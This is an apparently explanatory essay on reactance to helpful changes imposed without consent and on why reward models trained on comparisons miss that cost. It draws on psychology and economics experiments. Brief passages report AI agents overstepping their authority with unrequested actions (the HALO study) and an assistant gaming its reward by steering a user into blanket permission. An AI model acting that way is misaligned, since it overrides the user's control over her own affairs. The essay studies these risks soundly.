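# Resistance to Beneficial Changes Made Without Asking, and Whether AI Can Predict It

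## Reactance and preference models

Psychological reactance is the unpleasant motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone has threatened or taken away. Psychologists use it to explain why people sometimes resist a change they would have chosen themselves. Suppose an AI assistant reorganises an office worker's calendar overnight, moving two meetings to free a morning for writing and resolving a clash on Thursday. She would have chosen the new schedule if the assistant had shown her both versions side by side and asked which she wanted. Because it didn't ask, she spends ten minutes moving everything back.

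An AI system that models what people value could get her taste in calendars exactly right and still fail to foresee those ten minutes. Much of the evidence on whether current systems fail in this way is indirect. The question has some urgency because consumer agents called Dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they "find ways to help before you ask", although purchases still need the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

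An imposition is a change, good or bad, that someone makes to another person's situation without asking first. The mode of change is how a change comes about. A person can request a change, accept an offer of one, find it set as a default, or have it imposed on her. Resistance is any observable opposition, such as refusing, complaining, working around the change or leaving. Reactance is one of several causes of resistance.

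### Brehm's theory

The social psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in a 1966 book, *A Theory of Psychological Reactance*. It starts from people's belief that certain things are theirs to decide, each of which Brehm called a freedom. Freedoms are specific, such as when to have lunch or what to think about school funding, and a person has one only if she knows about it and feels able to use it. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, points out that nobody can threaten a freedom the person does not perceive, so its loss arouses no reactance. An executive whose secretary has always run the diary may feel nothing when software takes over the job, but the office worker may feel reactance because she has always scheduled her own meetings.

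The freedom also has to matter to her, and reactance grows with its importance. Brehm expected reactance to be especially strong where only one option could meet a need. Losing a favourite food is worse for a hungry person with nothing else to eat than for one with a full cupboard. He also expected more reactance when a larger share of a person's freedoms came under threat. In their review of the field, *Don't Tread on Me*, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) find little research on either prediction, and the few tests of the second have had conflicting results.

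The next element is the freedom threat, the person's perception that someone is limiting a choice she believed was hers. A ban removes the choice, while a pushy recommendation only makes it harder to exercise. The theory doesn't require the event to be harmful, and Rosenberg and colleagues include beneficial events, such as a favour that leaves the recipient feeling pressed to return it. A threat to one freedom can also imply threats to others. If the assistant moves meetings tonight, it may start declining invitations tomorrow, and Brehm argues that these implied losses add to the reactance.

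The person then tries to get the freedom back. The most direct way is defiance, which researchers call a boomerang effect when people end up doing the opposite of what someone wanted. The lost option may also become more appealing, so that the office worker starts to like her old Tuesday slot, though she never did while she had it. Or she may criticize the source of the change, telling her colleagues that the assistant is useless. People who can do none of this sometimes find substitutes, such as watching others do the forbidden thing. If they keep trying and failing, they may stop feeling reactance and feel something like resignation instead. Silence some months after an imposed change is therefore poor evidence that nobody minded it.

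### Anger, negative thoughts and personality

For decades researchers inferred reactance from its supposed results. Brehm and Sharon Brehm held in 1981 that nobody could measure it directly, which made it tempting to blame reactance whenever a message failed. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen disagreed in 2005. In two experiments, one about flossing and one about student drinking, they varied how strongly a message threatened the reader's freedom and compared four accounts of how the threat changes attitudes: through silent counterarguing, through anger, through both separately, or through both combined in a single response. The combined account fitted best on both topics. According to Reynolds-Tylus, a later meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants also supported it. To measure reactance, researchers ask participants to rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message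 made them and to write down what they were thinking as they read, and coders then count the negative thoughts.

But people can be angry and critical for reasons unrelated to freedom, and a page of grammatical errors may be enough to provoke them. Levine and Kim (2017), in *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang*, found that personal insults and poor arguments produced the same combination of anger and negative thoughts as freedom threats did. The measure alone therefore cannot identify reactance, so careful studies first check whether the person perceived a threat, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". Most of the testing also used persuasive messages, and *Applying reactance theory to study consumer responses to COVID restrictions* treats it as an open question whether the model applies to actual restrictions. The calendar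 assistant is closer to a restriction, since it acted without trying to persuade anyone.

Some researchers treat reactance as a trait as well as a passing state, meaning that some people are more prone than others to see threats to their freedom and resent them. They usually measure the trait with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used eleven statements based on that scale, including "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". The trait sometimes predicts how people will respond. In a vaccination study that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory aroused more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people who scored high on the trait. Critics say such scales explain little and may only measure emotion. An AI assistant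 that sorted its users by how prone they are to reactance would therefore be relying on a disputed measure.

Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, adapted items from the Hong scale to software. They showed 328 people videos of someone using eight everyday applications, including a thermostat, a navigation system and a social media app. Participants expected more reactance in the social media case, which the researchers suggest may be because the setting is personal and touches on identity. That would fit Brehm's condition that the freedom must matter. But participants rated how the user in the video might react, so the study measured onlookers' predictions of reactance.

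### Reactance as the pursuit of a goal

Describing reactance as anger and negative thoughts doesn't explain why a forbidden thing should become more attractive. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) proposes a mechanism from goal systems theory, in which goals and the means of reaching them form a network in memory, with broad needs such as autonomy and personal control at the top. The links in the network share a limited total strength. When one action serves two goals, each link weakens and the action seems less useful for either. When an action serves one goal and damages another, the damage makes it seem more effective for the goal it serves. For example, the worse ice cream seems for a diet, the more enjoyable it seems. The office worker loses her free morning when she drags the meetings back, and on this account the loss is part of what makes moving them feel like taking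 charge.

If reactance comes from a need for autonomy, meeting that need in another way should lower reactance even when the restriction stays in place. Schumpe and Leander cite an experiment in which people who read a threatening message about skin cancer felt less reactance when it offered two ways to protect themselves, sunscreen or clothing, than when it offered one. In earlier experiments by Schumpe and others, people who could first express an opinion about a decoy then reacted less against an advertised product. Schumpe and Leander's 2025 article is a theoretical proposal, and at least one of the experiments it draws on inferred reactance from people's attitudes without measuring it. If the proposal is right, though, the office worker objects because she has a standing need to run her own affairs, which a better calendar would not meet.

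### Other reasons to resist

She may also have moved the meetings back for reasons unrelated to freedom. She might simply dislike the new schedule. If she writes badly in the morning, for example, she would have turned it down as an offer too. Or she might not have wanted to relearn her calendar. She knew where everything was, and even a change she had requested would have left her looking in the wrong place for some days. Because requested and imposed changes both require relearning, a fair test of reactance has to compare people who requested a change with people who had the same change imposed on them.

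Distrust of the source is harder to distinguish from reactance. A user who suspects that an assistant serves its maker's interests has reason to undo its work whether or not it asked. This ambiguity dates from the theory's first years. In 1966, Brehm and Cole found that people who received an unrequested favour when it was important for them to be free of obligation were less willing to reciprocate than people who had received none. Greenberg and Saxe (1975), in *Importance of Locus of Help Initiation and Type of Outcome*, recount the disagreement that followed. Brehm and Cole attributed the result to reactance, while another psychologist, Schopler, argued that the favour went so far beyond expected behaviour that recipients attributed it to the giver's own needs. People can also restore a freedom by disparaging the source, so a low opinion of the assistant could as easily be a result of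 reactance as a separate cause of resistance.

Help can also make people feel less competent. In a 1974 experiment by Broll and colleagues, which Greenberg and Saxe discuss, people working on a difficult logic problem liked a consultant less when they had asked for his help than when he had offered it. Broll's explanation was that asking for help amounts to admitting a lack of ability. Reactance seems unlikely to explain this result, because the people who asked had chosen to get help.

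Greenberg and Saxe asked 149 students to imagine borrowing a library book from a classmate. In one version the student asked for the book, in another the classmate offered it, and in the third the student declined it but the classmate brought it anyway. Students liked the classmate more when they had asked for the book than when he had offered it. They did not like him significantly less for imposing it than for offering it, and when the book proved useful, his average rating was marginally higher in the imposed version (7.64 against 7.46 out of 10). Greenberg and Saxe suspected that people who ask for something infer from asking that they needed it. The results are evidence against a simple rule that people always respond worst to imposed help, although borrowing an imagined book poses very little threat.

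*Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968) came closer to the calendar case because it held the outcome fixed at what each person already wanted. Ninety female students expected to write essays on political questions, and each believed that a partner would choose the side they both took. Each then received a note assigning her the side she already favoured. The note either asked whether that was all right with her or simply announced the decision. Students who were asked moved slightly further towards their original view. Those who were told, and expected four more notes like it, moved away from the view they had held minutes earlier by about 4 points on a 31-point scale. Among students who expected only one note, the difference between being told and being asked was too small to distinguish from chance.

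Dislike of the outcome cannot explain that shift, and neither can the effort of relearning, since the students had nothing to relearn. They rated the high-handed partner about as likable and competent as the polite one, which is evidence against distrust. Wounded self-esteem also fits poorly, because their confidence in their opinions did not appear to fall. These checks are rough, since each group had thirty students and confidence about church-school funding was used as a proxy for self-esteem. Reactance is still the most likely explanation, at least where people expect the impositions to continue.

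### Preference models and learning from behaviour

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options a person would choose or rate higher. To build one, developers first collect judgements. They might show people two answers to the same question, or two layouts of the same week, and have them mark the better one. The model takes in a description of each option and outputs a numerical score. These scores are close to arbitrary early in training. Training then uses the judgements to adjust the model's internal settings so that the options people picked tend to score higher than those they passed over, using a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability of choice. Ratings can be used more directly. If people gave a layout four stars out of five, training pushes the model's output towards four. With enough examples, the model can score weeks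 that nobody has judged.

Developers of chatbots and agents use preference models to train other AI systems. The system being trained produces many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more common. A preference model used this way is called a reward model.

Learning values from behaviour does not need judges. The system records what a person does, such as accepting an invitation, shortening a meeting or switching off a feature, and infers the wants that would make those actions sensible. This requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions, commonly that people mostly pick what they like best and occasionally make mistakes. Under this assumption, the ten minutes the office worker spent dragging meetings back are strong evidence that she prefers her old week. But distrust or reactance could have produced the same clicks,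 and in the case of reactance she would still choose the new week if she saw the two side by side. Training on side-by-side comparisons avoids that mistake, but the judge chooses between two finished weeks, and her choice does not show how she would react if someone imposed the better one.

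## Why a model of outcomes can miss the cost of not being asked

Economists usually describe what people want as preferences over results, as a side-by-side comparison does. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) argued that people also get pleasure or displeasure from the process that produces a result, whatever the result is. They called this procedural utility. Their opening example is of academics who agree completely with a decision but are still unhappy because nobody consulted them.

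Researchers trace procedural utility to people's needs for autonomy, competence and connection to others, and cite Brehm's work on reactance, the resistance people feel when they lose a freedom. Procedural utility is broader than reactance, because a tax official who treats people with contempt lowers their procedural utility without taking away any choice. Some of the evidence comes from lawsuits worth up to $800,000, in which litigants could accept an arbitration award or go to trial. Their view of how fair the arbitration was predicted their decision better than the award did. But the study relied on litigants' own judgements of fairness, and people may call a process fair partly because they think it got the right answer.

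An economist could object that being consulted is just one more outcome. Frey and colleagues accept this if outcomes include everything people value, but they complain that economists in practice count mostly money. A developer building a preference model faces the same decision when choosing what to include in the description of each option.

### What cancels in a comparison

The standard way to build a reward model, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

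P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here a and b are the two options, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and P is the probability that a judge picks a. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for a gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 2 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 100.

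Now suppose the office worker values a change at its benefit, B, minus a cost, C, that depends on the mode of change:

V = B(outcome) − C(mode)

Suppose the new week benefits her by 2 and the old week by 0. Offering her the new week subtracts nothing from her benefit, while imposing it subtracts 3.

| What she compares | Difference in value | Chance she prefers the new week |
|---|---|---|
| Both weeks offered | 2 − 0 = 2 | 88% |
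| Both weeks imposed | (2 − 3) − (0 − 3) = 2 | 88% |
| New week imposed, old week left alone | (2 − 3) − 0 = −1 | 27% |

When both weeks come to her in the same way, the cost cancels out when one week's value is subtracted from the other's. She would make the same choices whether the cost was 0, 3 or 300, so a developer can't learn anything about it from such comparisons, however many they collect. A model trained on them rates the new week 2 higher than the other and predicts that she will welcome it. But when the assistant imposes that week on her, it is worth −1 to her and she objects.

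This is one case of a general result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So if the prompt explains that the assistant acted without asking, and both options share that prompt, the cost of not being asked still drops out of the comparison. More data doesn't always solve problems of this kind, because several reward functions often fit equally well even when the data are unlimited (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

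The missing amount is mostly harmless for a chatbot. It has to answer every prompt, so a ranking of the possible answers is enough, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that their training method leads to the same best behaviour whatever the missing amount is. An agent that can act, ask or leave things alone does need that amount, because it is choosing between those modes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a similar problem in tasks that can end early. Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which behaviour is best, because it changes whether carrying on is worthwhile, but the predicted preferences stay the same.

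Comparing people's choices when a change is offered with their choices when it would be imposed would reveal the cost of not being asked. Suppose people choose the new week over the old one 88% of the time when someone offers them both, but only 27% of the time when they must choose between having the new week imposed and keeping the old one. The formula converts those percentages into leads of 2 and −1, so the cost of imposition is the difference, 3. If the choices were hypothetical, people would still be predicting their own reactions. Experiments that measure how much people value the right to decide try to avoid this weakness by using real stakes.

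### When the cost depends on what changes

The cost of not being asked cancels out only if it is the same whatever the change. Some evidence suggests it is. Frey and colleagues cite a representative sample of British workers in which people with a say in setting their pay were more satisfied with it, and the gain was as large for high earners as for low earners. But many studies of lawsuits find that people mind an unfair procedure more when they lose, and Frey and colleagues conclude that the values of a process and its outcome are not perfectly separable.

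Brehm's theory also predicts that the cost of not being asked varies, since reactance grows with the importance of the threatened freedom. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might take on. How much respondents wanted automation varied substantially between areas of life, and they wanted it less where they worried that it would make their lives less fulfilling. Reluctance to delegate is not the same as resentment at losing a choice, but the survey suggests that the cost is unlikely to be fixed.

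A simple way to write a varying cost is to multiply two numbers, k for how intrusive the mode is and w for how much the choice matters to the person:

V = B(outcome) − k(mode) × w(outcome)

Suppose the assistant makes two changes without asking. Moving the office worker's meetings gives her a free morning, a benefit of 2, but she cares who decides about her meetings, so not being asked subtracts 3. Changing the colours of her calendar labels has a benefit of 1, and not being asked subtracts only 0.5. If she compares the two changes afterwards, she rates the moved meetings at −1 and the new colours at 0.5. A model trained on many answers like hers learns that people prefer new colours to a free morning by 1.5 points. If someone had offered her both changes first, she would have preferred the free morning by 1 point.

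The model's estimate of the outcomes now includes the cost of not being asked, which can lead to worse choices even when she requests a change. If she later asks for the most useful improvement the assistant can make, it will suggest colours. Star ratings don't solve the problem, because her rating of an imposed change combines the benefit and the cost in a single number. Separating them requires ratings of the same change under another mode.

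### Three ways to get the prediction wrong

The simplest failure is that the model has no input for whether a change was offered or imposed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model. A researcher can check for this failure by describing the same change once as an offer and once as an imposition. A model without that input will predict the same reaction to both.

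A model may instead account for whether a change is offered or imposed, but give this the wrong weight. If it subtracts 1 for imposing a change when it should subtract 3, it still predicts that the office worker will welcome her new week. If it subtracts 10, the assistant will ask permission for everything, which is also a burden. In *ProAgent* (2025), a study of an assistant that uses sensor data to decide when to help, participants often found generic questions about whether they needed help an unnecessary interruption. They preferred concrete information such as arrival times and price comparisons. Detecting a wrong weight requires measuring the reactions of people who were actually offered a change and people who had one imposed, then checking whether the model predicts the size of the difference between the two groups.

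A model may be right on average but wrong about who will object. Suppose a change benefits every user by 2 points, but not being asked takes away 1 point for half of them and 5 for the other half. The average loss is 3, so a model that uses only the average predicts that everyone will mildly object, when half would welcome the change and half would strongly object. The model would still pass any test of group averages alone.

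Comparison data can also hide how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the data leaves out something that affects people's choices, which they call hidden context, standard training ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule depends on how often an option beats the others. Suppose seven people in ten slightly prefer having a change imposed to going without it, a gain of 1 each, while the other three hate it, a loss of 4 each. The change wins most of the comparisons even though people lose 0.5 on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training models to output a range of possible scores for each option. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign of hidden context, though it doesn't identify what was left out.

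### Giving the model the mode

The mathematics allows a developer to make the mode an input, so that the model scores an imposed week separately from an offered one. Developers also often build a reward model by adding a final scoring layer to a language model, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about resentment of meddling, from novels with interfering relatives to complaints about software updates. A reward model built this way might predict the office worker's annoyance without training on any comparisons across modes. Training on comparisons that hold the mode fixed would not teach it either to use or to ignore what it had learned from that text. The derivation therefore limits only what a model can learn from those comparisons.

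Models may not make full use of such an input. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built more than 20,000 examples in which one context makes one of two answers better and another context reverses the preference. The models they tested did better with the context but sometimes failed to take full account of it. Training on the reversals greatly improved performance, and a 7-billion-parameter model then beat GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time. A developer could write similar examples in which people requested a change in one context and nobody asked them about it in the other.

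Pitis and colleagues also show that a preference model's error is at most the sum of the error it would make given the true context and the error that comes from inferring the context wrongly. A calendar assistant has to infer whether the office worker regards the decision as hers, though not whether it asked her. Brehm's theory makes regarding the decision as one's own a condition of reactance.

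In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that language models' answers diverged from people's when small changes in wording greatly altered the meaning. This happened even with Centaur, a model trained on responses from psychology experiments. The difference between a change someone agreed to and one nobody mentioned to her can also come down to a few words. Models have improved since, so the finding is best read as a weakness to check for.

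Some existing data vary how a change is introduced. *Proactive Agent* (2024) aimed to train an assistant to propose tasks its user would accept and to stay silent when the user needed no help. Records of accepted and rejected proposals can teach a model what people think of unrequested offers, but they don't cover actions taken without asking.

In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 expert annotators judge 8,000 responses from ten models in invented everyday situations. Nobody had asked the agents for help, and an agent could do nothing, draw the user's attention to something, prepare something for later, or carry out an action. The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and in 61% of those the agent had stepped in too early or gone too far. That figure overstates how often agents imposed on users, because acting too early is different from taking a decision away. The rejected responses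 whose timing was good give a closer measure. Among these, reminders tended to do too little, while executed actions tended to exceed what the evidence or the agent's authority supported. However, the annotators were judging on behalf of fictional people and did not have to live with the results.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked participants to choose between "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never" for actions they had requested and actions they had not. In one item, the assistant must pay a small fee to finish an errand the user gave it. In another, it decides to buy an optional travel pass that the user didn't request. Because a necessary fee and an optional pass are different purchases, the answers mix the value of the outcome with the cost of not being asked. Describing the same purchase as requested in one item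 and unrequested in another would separate them.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that extra inputs are enough. They criticise views they call preferentist, including the view that an AI system serves a person well if it acts to satisfy her preferences. They call preference a thin concept because it ranks two options without showing why one is better. People construct their preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as helpfulness and honesty, so a model that has only the ranking is unlikely to generalise to new situations in ways people would endorse. The office worker might choose the new week because it frees a morning or because she likes having picked it herself. Either reason could lead to the same click, but if the assistant decides for her, she gets the free morning without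 having picked the week herself.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by several values, weighs those values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. Having a say could be one of the values, with a weight that changes from case to case.

They accept that a single score from a reward model with context as an input may be adequate for a system of limited scope, such as one that plans travel or buys groceries. Managing a calendar seems similar. But how much people mind an imposed change is hard to judge from one setting alone, because it can depend on what they expect to happen next, as it did for Sensenig and Brehm's students. The office worker may mind a moved meeting more once the assistant has also started answering her email.

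Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that a system that adds up rewards across contexts has an incentive to steer its user into contexts that score well. An assistant that loses points for unrequested changes could raise its total by persuading the user to permit all changes on the first day. Every later change would then count as authorised, even if she no longer felt that her calendar was her own.

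*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that philosophers increasingly question whether a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. One possible answer is to describe those values to the model directly. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could pick which of two responses a user would prefer, given a profile with about 200 statements of values, drawn from an international survey, and four style preferences. The best models were right less than 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with more than 99% when they saw only the relevant statements. The higher figure was partly guaranteed, because the study kept only conversations that a strong model had judged perfectly from the relevant statements. Still, the drop shows that these models, which newer ones have since overtaken, had trouble finding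 what mattered in a long description of a person. A model could miss a line about hating interference in the same way.

Another answer is that a preference model doesn't have to be complete. Developers can release a system, collect objections and revise it, much as a legislature can improve a law without a theory of perfect justice. This works best when objections reach the developers in a form they can interpret, but an office worker who quietly drags her meetings back to their old times doesn't tell them why.

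## Experiments in which people lose a choice or are told what to do

Researchers can't separate reactance from distrust or dislike using a record of dragged meetings, but they sometimes can with an experiment. They give similar people the same thing in different ways and compare the responses. Psychologists have mostly varied the wording, asking participants to read a forceful or a mild version of the same advice. Economists have varied people's actual options and powers, often with money at stake. Their experiments are closer to the calendar case, but in some of them people may simply have disliked the imposed result.

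### Messages that give orders

Li and Shi (2026), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, pooled 146 results from 33 studies dated 2005 to 2024. They compared forceful messages, which strongly threaten the reader's freedom, with mild ones, which threaten it weakly. In this kind of research, forceful messages use phrases such as "must" and "have to", while mild ones use "could" or "consider". Li and Shi report each effect as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Forceful language increased reactance overall (r = .20), anger (r = .21) and negative thoughts (r = .17).

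Reactance was almost the same whether a message stressed the gains from following the advice or the losses from ignoring it (r = −.02, from 12 results). Readers seem to have minded being told what to do more than they minded negative content. According to *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's summary of the research, reactance was higher for text-only messages than for richer forms such as video. It was also higher when messages concerned habitual behaviour, perhaps because people protect the freedoms they use regularly. The office worker, who schedules meetings every day, has such a freedom.

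Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results broadly matched the theory's predictions but varied widely between studies. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, describes the sequence that Ma and colleagues tested. Forceful words make people feel that someone is limiting their choice, that feeling is strongly associated with reactance, and people who feel more reactance are less persuaded. The last link was consistent but fairly weak. The number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so we can't estimate reactance by counting words such as "must".

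The two meta-analyses probably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate ones. They also provide little information about whether readers already wanted to do what the messages urged. Some people who see campaigns about smoking or drinking would like to cut down and others would not, and an average over all readers combines the two groups.

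### What a correlation of .20 means for one person

If the correlation between which version of a message people read and how much reactance they report is r = .20, the version accounts for only 4% of the differences between people in reported reactance (.20 squared). The rest depends on their history, their mood, the topic, measurement error and other factors.

If equal numbers of people read each version and their reactance scores form two bell curves of the same width, the two groups' averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart. About 58% of those who read the forceful version score above the midpoint between the averages, compared with 42% of those who read the mild one. Someone who guessed from the wording alone whether a reader scored above the midpoint would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

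But the same difference can matter a great deal to a company. If it sent a million users a forceful message instead of a mild one, about 160,000 more would land above the midpoint. The company could be confident of that total and still have little idea which users they were. A model that also used each user's habits and past reactions might predict better, since .20 reflects only what can be predicted from one fact about the message.

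The effect of forceful wording on persuasion is harder to estimate. Li and Shi found that angrier readers were less persuaded (r = −.23), as were readers with more negative thoughts (r = −.18). But nobody assigned readers to be angry, and some may have become angry because they already disagreed with the message. Even if the whole association came from anger reducing persuasion, the average effect of forceful wording through anger would be small, roughly .21 × −.23, or about −.05.

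### How often people do the opposite

According to the university's summary, bossy messages drive audiences to do the exact opposite of what they are told. Li and Shi's correlations support a weaker conclusion, that people who feel more reactance are less persuaded. Someone who has ten drinks a week might cut down to four after reading a polite leaflet. If a bossy leaflet gets her down only to seven, it has provoked resistance but still helped. She has done the opposite only if she drinks more than before, say twelve a week. Lower average persuasion is compatible with either response.

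Evidence on other persuasive messages suggests that such reversals are uncommon. Rode et al. (2022) pooled studies in which people learned how many scientists agree about climate change. The messages moved attitudes about a tenth of a standard deviation in the intended direction, with little evidence of backfire, although conservatives may resist them. This evidence bears only indirectly on reactance, because a statement about what scientists think threatens freedom less than an order does. A minority could also have moved the other way despite the small positive average.

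Reversals happen in some conditions. In Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, they occurred among students who expected a partner to keep dictating to them. Unusually for research on messages, the researchers knew in advance what each participant wanted.

### What people pay to keep a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) measured how much money people would give up to keep making a decision themselves. By contrast, people can say how annoyed they are without giving up anything.

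Two people, a principal and an agent, played a game about a project that could pay them both. The principal began with the right to decide. Whoever held that right chose between two versions of the project, and the two players could prefer different ones. The same person chose an effort level, which cost money and set the project's chance of success. The principal had to name the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the right. At that level, keeping the right and giving it up were equally attractive to her.

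Each of those alternatives was a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Later in the session, the researchers showed the principal both gambles without mentioning who decided, and measured the certain sum she thought each was worth. A principal who cared only about money should have valued them equally. On average, principals valued the agent's gamble 16.7% more than their own, so a principal would keep a gamble worth $10 to her until the agent's was worth about $11.67. Most participants were willing to pay something for the right to decide, and the result held across ten versions of the game with different payoffs and costs.

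The amount rose with the stakes, which is further evidence that how much people mind not being asked varies. People who valued the right highly in one game also tended to do so in others. This suggests a fairly stable personal preference that a model could learn from someone's earlier choices.

People also placed a higher value on the right to decide itself in games where the principal's interests were closer to the agent's. They may still give up a decision most readily to someone who wants the same things, since they have less money to lose. But an assistant that shares its user's goals can't assume that she will be indifferent to who decides.

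The principal in this experiment herself set the terms on which she would give up the right, so the 16.7% measures how much she values keeping a decision. She might react more strongly if someone simply took it. The project also determined the agent's earnings, and some principals may have enjoyed having power over another person. Bartling and colleagues mention Adam Smith's remarks on the love of domination. Someone who wants to run her own calendar may have less of that motive, so the percentage does not apply directly to her.

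### A minimum that generous people would have exceeded

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied what happens when one person restricts another. Kessler and Leider (2014), in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*, used a very similar game, in which an agent starts with 120 units, worth five cents each, and can send any number of them to a principal, who receives twice that number. The principal can let the agent choose freely or require her to send at least 4.

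An agent who planned to send 30 units loses nothing she wanted when someone forbids her to send fewer than 4. If she then sends only 20, the restriction itself must have changed her mind. For generous agents, the game closely resembles losing a choice but still getting what they would have chosen. This isn't true for selfish agents, because the minimum forces them to send units they would have kept.

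In one version of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, with 72 agents, the average transfer fell from 23 units without a minimum to 17.5 with one. Principals who set a minimum were worse off on average, because they lost more from generous agents giving less than they gained from forcing selfish agents to give more.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing that average loss. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. They largely confirmed that some agents send less when controlled, but the reduction was usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. Kessler and Leider describe the same pattern in other attempts. They also point out that one apparent failure, by Hagemann in 2007, found a drop of 5.3 units, almost as large as the original 5.5, but may have had too few agents (30 in each group) to detect it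 reliably. The net effect of control depends on who is playing, since the share of people who respond badly to it has differed between laboratories in different countries (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2020).

For a calendar assistant, the reaction matters more than the disputed average. Control helps in this game because it restrains people who would otherwise keep the money. The office worker has no selfish reason to sabotage her own week, so overriding her has no such benefit to offset her annoyance.

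Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also found a gap between what people said and what they did. After the game, participants answered questions about how motivated they would be in imaginary jobs with and without control. Their answers resembled those from Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, although their behaviour in the game had not matched Falk and Kosfeld's results. The researchers then ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee regardless of their choices. In this version, the costs of control outweighed the benefits. One reason may be that generosity with imaginary money costs people nothing, so few are selfish and imposing a minimum gains little. Control can therefore look more harmful in hypothetical choices than in choices with real stakes, and much of the other evidence on mandates comes from hypothetical choices.

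Reactance is also only one explanation for why the generous agents send less when the principal imposes a minimum. The minimum suggests that the principal expects to be cheated, and an agent may feel insulted. Kessler and Leider review economic models in which control makes agents think that selfishness is normal or care less about the principal's good opinion. None of these models involves a wish to restore a lost freedom.

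### Agreeing to the same restriction

Kessler and Leider tested whether it mattered how the minimum was set. In their baseline, players learned their roles, and then the principal could impose a minimum on the agent. In another version, a randomly chosen player decided on the minimum before anyone knew the roles, and so might end up bound by it. In a third, the minimum applied only if both players had agreed to it beforehand.

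Agents held back effort in response to the minimum only in the baseline, where one person restricted another. Control worked somewhat better when either player could have been restricted, and best when both had agreed to it. The required transfer was 4 units in every condition, so the size of the restriction can't explain the difference.

This is some of the clearest evidence that people respond to how a change is made as well as to what it changes. It doesn't isolate reactance, because a rule that might bind the person who set it is also less of an accusation. In the version that required agreement, the agents who faced a minimum had all voted for one, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

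Research on work has produced similar results. In a 1990 experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, which Kessler and Leider cite, workers who could vote on a tax system became more productive over time than workers who had one imposed on them. In another study from the same year, employees reacted less negatively to pay cuts when the process was fair. Fairness there softened the reaction to an unwelcome change. In the calendar case, the question is whether an unfair process can spoil a welcome change, which is a different effect and may differ in size.

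### Defaults, recommendations and mandates

Many changes made without asking leave people free to reverse them. A default, for example, takes effect unless the person chooses something else. Bruns and Perino (2023), in *The role of autonomy and reactance for nudging*, compared defaults, recommendations and mandates for the same contribution to climate protection. People felt that a default threatened their freedom more than a recommendation did, but less than a mandate. We would expect this order if the feeling depends on how hard it is to choose something else.

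Behaviour doesn't necessarily follow the same order. *Point at, Nudge, or Push Private Provisions to a Public Good* (Bruns and Perino, 2021) reports an online experiment that varied whether people faced a recommendation, a default or a mandatory minimum, and who they were told was behind it, such as experts or politicians. Among people already highly motivated to give, defaults could reduce contributions compared with both recommendations and mandatory minimums. The source seemed to make little difference. These people wanted to protect the climate, though perhaps not by the amount the default set. They may have resented the default, but they may also have taken it as a sign of how much was enough, which would lower generous contributions without any resistance.

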